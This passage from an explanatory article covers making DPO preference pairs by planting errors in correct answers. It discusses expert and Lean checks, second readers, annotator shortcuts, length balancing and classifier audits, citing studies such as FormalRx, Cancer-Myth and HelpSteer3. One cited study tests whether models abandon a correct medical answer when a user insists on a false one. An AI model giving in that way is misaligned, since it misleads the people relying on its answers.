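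The benefit of mixing also seems to shrink as models improve. *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* reports results for Qwen2.5-7B, which already solved 74.4% of the MATH problems before training. Sampled pairs alone raised this to 75.00%, and adding edited pairs raised it to 75.06%, a difference of three problems in 5,000. For Ministral-8B, which started at 53.6%, the edited pairs added 0.7 points. Models with 70 and 72 billion parameters gained between 1.0 and 1.4 points on MATH from the whole procedure.

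A stronger model makes fewer small slips, so training on corrupted answers has less to correct. On a set of 30 hard competition problems, training on both kinds of pair didn't help either of the larger models solve any more of them. The team attributes these failures to causes other than subtle errors, so changing a number or dropping a term in a correct solution would not have shown the models what they were doing wrong.

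## How are the pairs checked, and what does checking change?

A corrupted answer is correctly labelled as rejected only if the original answer was correct and the edit made it wrong. Even a correctly labelled pair can teach the model the wrong thing if the two answers also differ in a way unrelated to the error. The table shows the four things a checker has to establish, using the dosing question from the first section, where the correct answer is 350 mg.

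| What the check must establish | How a dosing pair could fail | Who or what can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen answer is right | The drug has a 300 mg limit that the answer ignores | A pharmacist |
| The rejected answer is wrong | The edit turned 350 mg into 0.35 g, which is the same dose | A pharmacist, or an answer key that allows for different units |
| The intended error is the only difference that matters | The edit also dropped a warning about kidney disease | Software can list the changes, but a pharmacist has to judge them |
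| No shortcut gives the label away | Rejected answers across the dataset are usually shorter | Software |

Checking whether an answer is right usually requires someone who knows the field, although a test suite can check a program and a calculator can check a sum. Checking for shortcuts requires no medical knowledge, but it requires the whole dataset, because a short rejected answer is harmless until there are thousands like it and a model can learn the pattern.

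An edit that leaves the answer correct is especially harmful, because DPO then lowers the probability of a correct answer. In Wu's experiments with reward models, wrong labels did the most damage on close pairs, and a rejected answer made by corrupting the chosen one is about as close to it as possible.

### How many items survive a check?

The available figures come from projects that used machine-written errors to test models or train error detectors. None of these projects made preference pairs, but their checks covered similar questions.

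*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models abandon a correct medical answer when a user insists on a false one. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a false claim to contradict each of 500 reference answers, and a licensed physician checked them all. The team replaced seven items. One "false" claim, that red meat is a source of iron in the diet, was true. In other cases, the question wasn't medical or the reference answer didn't address it, and one record was a duplicate. If these items had been used as preference pairs, the claim about red meat would have been a correct answer marked as rejected, and a reference answer that missed the question would have been a poor answer marked as chosen.

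*Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lost far more items to checking. Language models wrote questions in the voice of cancer patients and their relatives that assume a myth, such as that colorectal cancer always means wearing a colostomy bag for life. The models also wrote the facts needed to correct each myth. Oncology physicians then checked that each question contained a false assumption and that the correction was medically sound, and kept 585 of 888. Some corrections clashed with the patient's story. They might explain, for instance, that surgery wasn't the only option when the patient was already having surgery. Others depended on something the question left out, such as the patient's age, which affects whether surgery is possible.

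In *FormalRx*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked with errors that a computer can partly check, in translations of mathematical statements from ordinary language into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. They started from 17,825 translations that they took to be correct. They left out two popular collections because earlier studies had found mistranslations in them, and an error in an original would have carried over into every altered copy.

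Claude Sonnet 4 inserted errors from a list of 28 types and produced about 70,000 wrong versions. One version changed a statement about the product of two functions into a statement about their sum. Lean accepted 56,673 of the versions as well formed. In a separate call, Claude Sonnet 4 then compared each of these with its original and classified the error again, and 52,521 passed this label check.

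The Lean check mainly removes broken code that a reader could reject without understanding the mathematics. Passing it doesn't show that a translation is wrong. The label check tests this more directly, but the same model made and judged the errors, so it may have missed the same things twice. Lean experts who reviewed samples judged 78% of the insertions and 86% of the reclassifications correct, while a separate spot check of 200 items found 98% correctly labelled. These checks seem to have used different standards, since the experts who reviewed the reclassifications also considered the error's location, the explanation and the suggested correction.

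| Project | Checker | Items checked | Items kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ping and colleagues | One physician | 500 false claims | 493 | 99% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Oncology physicians | 888 patient questions | 585 | 66% |
| Wang and colleagues, form | Lean | About 70,000 altered statements | 56,673 | 81% |
| Wang and colleagues, label | Claude Sonnet 4 | 56,673 altered statements | 52,521 | 93% |

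We can't rank the three projects by these percentages, because they measure different things. A false claim only has to contradict a reference answer, while a patient question has to fit a detailed story and come with a suitable correction. A high share can also mean that the checker was lenient. Only *FormalRx* used its items for training, and it didn't train on the unchecked items for comparison, so we can't tell how much its checks improved the result.

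The pools also differed before anyone checked them. Zhu and colleagues had kept only questions on which a model failed to correct the false assumption, as judged by another model. A question with no false assumption could easily pass this filter, because the model would have nothing to correct. OpenAI asked its contractors to keep only planted errors that a critic model missed. This can let through similar mistakes, because a critic will also find nothing when there is no error.

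Suppose that 5% of edits leave the answer correct, and that a critic finds no error in 90% of those and misses 20% of the real errors. Out of 1,000 edits, the critic passes 45 harmless ones and 190 with real errors. Keeping only these edits, to select for difficulty, raises the share of failed edits from 5% to 19%. A team that selects for difficulty therefore needs an expert check more than one that doesn't, and should run it after the selection, as Zhu and colleagues did.

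### What does a second reader add?

Experts miss errors too, so some teams have a second person verify the first person's labels. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, did this for 900 answers from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. The errors were the models' own. The 14 annotators, all faculty members or graduate students, spent about 90 hours, or six minutes per answer. They discarded only 3.8% of cases, either because people could reasonably disagree about whether the answer was wrong or because its faults, such as bad grammar, were outside the study's scope.

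Six minutes is short compared with the median of 29 minutes that clinicians in FindTheFlaws reported for each medical question. Kamoi and colleagues designed their tasks to be easy for people to judge. The models wrote mathematics problems that had to meet a list of requirements, checked claims against a passage of evidence, or decided whether a factual question could be answered. Judging the results required only school mathematics and facts found in Wikipedia, so a dosing answer or a legal opinion would take longer to check.

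The team also tested how well experts could find the errors, using 35 answers from each of six sets. The experts' average F1 score was 95.7. They found between 97% and 100% of the errors in Llama 2's answers, but in GPT-4's they found 95% in the evidence task, 86% in the task about answerable questions and 82% in the mathematics problems. The samples were small, and the last figure amounts to about four missed errors out of 22. Still, the stronger model's errors were harder to find, and newer models' errors may well be even harder.

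Kamoi and colleagues don't report how accurate the labels were before the second reading, so we can't tell how many mistakes that reading caught. If two people each missed 18% of the errors and their misses were unrelated, both would miss only about 3%. The share would probably be higher in practice, because readers tend to miss the same difficult errors, and someone who has seen a colleague's verdict may be inclined to agree with it.

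For a planted error, the second reader could judge the answer twice, first without the author's record of the error and then with it. The first reading would show how hard the error is to notice, and the second would show whether it really is an error. An expert who misses the error at first but agrees with the record afterwards has confirmed the label. Experts will still disagree about some insertions. In *FormalRx*, two experts judging the same insertion agreed on whether it was correct in 32 of 38 cases.

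### When editors take the easy way out

Checking can also reveal that annotators aren't following their instructions. In *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), some annotators wrote comments on how to improve a model's answers, and others edited the answers to follow those comments. Early on, many editors ignored the comments and changed whatever they thought needed changing. Their edits shortened the answers by 122 characters on average, from about 1,717 to 1,595. When the team had the same answers edited again according to the comments, the new edits lengthened them by 33 characters on average. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first editors were tempted to delete text because deleting is easier than writing.

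These editors were supposed to improve the answers, so the bad edits were accidental. The team used a bad and a good edit of the same answer as rejected and chosen examples to train a reward model for edits. Bad edits made up half of the rejected examples. The other half were unedited copies of the original answer, because a model trained to imitate the human editors changed nothing in around 30% of cases.

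After reinforcement learning with this reward model, the editing model stopped returning unchanged copies, but the edited answers improved little, if at all. The score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions, rose from 86.4 to 87.0, within the margin of error, while the score on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 64.4 to 62.8. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the bad edits from the effect of the copies.

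Someone paid to plant errors is also tempted to delete a sentence or change a digit, because that is quicker than carrying a misread unit through a whole calculation. In Ma and colleagues' pilot for their news summaries, some workers only added or deleted sentences. If reviewers accept any edit that makes an answer wrong, the dataset will probably fill up with easy errors, and many of its rejected answers will be shorter than the chosen ones.

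One safeguard in *HelpSteer3* could be adapted to planted errors. Editors had to summarise their changes, and a language model compared each summary with the comments so that the team could discard any comment the editor hadn't acted on. A reviewer of planted errors could likewise compare the error the expert was asked to plant, the expert's own note and the actual difference between the two texts.

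### Keeping length from giving the label away

A team can also limit a shortcut while making the pairs. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, models read two texts about the same event and list the statements that agree, contradict each other, or appear in only one text. The weak model that supplied most of the rejected lists left out correct items, added wrong ones, or replaced correct items with wrong ones. If most rejected lists had items missing, the model in training could lower its loss just by writing longer lists.

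The team therefore set a target mix of errors for each kind of list. The last column below, which isn't from the paper, gives the accuracy someone would get by trying to pick out the rejected list only by counting items, and guessing when the two lists are equally long.

| Statements to list | Replaced | Left out | Added | Accuracy from counting items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those that agree | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
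| Those that conflict | 45% | 15% | 40% | 62.5% |
| Those in only one text | 55% | 30% | 15% | 57.5% |

Replacements have the largest share because they leave the number of items about the same. For agreeing statements, the effects of the other errors on length cancel out, so length doesn't indicate which list was rejected. The rejected list is more often the longer one for conflicting statements and the shorter one for statements in only one text, so in those two cases the mix makes length a weaker clue but doesn't remove it.

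The team also limited the difference in length between the rejected and correct lists to a quarter of the correct list or one item, whichever was more. A typical list of agreeing statements has eight items, so a rejected version could have at most two more or two fewer. Lists of conflicts usually have about two items, so even a difference of one is large.

When no answer from the weak model was suitable, the team corrupted the correct list automatically. They took the wrong items from the same two texts, for example by putting a pair of conflicting statements into a list of agreeing ones. An item about another event would have been easy to reject by its topic alone.

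DPO on these pairs worked less well than fine-tuning on the correct lists. DPO raised Qwen3-8B's score for finding agreements from 40.7 to 46.3, while fine-tuning raised it to 60.0. The score for conflicts fell from 22.7 to 18.6 with DPO but rose to 50.8 with fine-tuning. The team suspects that the two lists in a pair often differed in too few items to give a strong signal. It reports no training run without the control on length, so the control's effect on these results is unclear.

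### Auditing the answers without the prompts

Length is easy to control because people know to look for it, but other traces are harder to anticipate. To compare with Claude's errors, *FormalRx* also used a script to alter the same mathematical statements by simple rules, such as changing a constant, changing an exponent, or turning an equality into an inequality. Lean accepted 58% of the results. A detector trained on them was right 97% of the time when it called a translation wrong, but it found only 5% of the wrong translations in the project's test set. Wang and colleagues conclude that it had learned to recognize superficial signs of the script's edits.

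That test favoured the detector trained on Claude's errors, because Claude had also produced the errors in the test set. On a separate collection of naturally occurring mistranslations, this detector reached an F1 score of 0.60, barely above the 0.57 that the same model scored without this training. The collection had a different balance of right and wrong translations, which may partly explain the weak result. None of the four checks tests whether a model would make the planted error on its own, so a dataset can pass all of them and still be unrealistic.

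A team can look for unknown traces by training a small classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones without seeing the prompts. The team gives the classifier the two answers of each pair in random order, trains it on most of the pairs and tests it on the rest. If the answers contain no clue, the classifier will be right about half the time. With 1,000 test pairs, chance would usually put its accuracy between 47% and 53%, so 60% would be a clear sign that the answers contain a clue.

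A warning doesn't always mean there is a shortcut, because some errors, such as "5 × 70 = 375", are recognisable without the prompt. It therefore helps to start with a classifier that uses only length and word counts and can't do arithmetic. If it beats chance, the words it relies on will often reveal the problem.

OpenAI's classifiers for tampered code, described earlier, are close to a published example of this audit, but the larger classifiers may have been recognising the actual bugs.

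Even a realistic mistake, like the expert's error in the dosing example, can create a shortcut. Without the prompt, a reader can't tell that the patient's weight was in kilograms rather than pounds. But if many rejected answers contain this error and the chosen answers never mention pounds, "lb" becomes a sign of a rejected answer. A model trained on such pairs might learn to avoid pounds even when the prompt gives the weight in pounds. The team could prevent this by adding questions that give the weight in pounds, with chosen answers that convert it correctly and rejected answers that treat it as kilograms.
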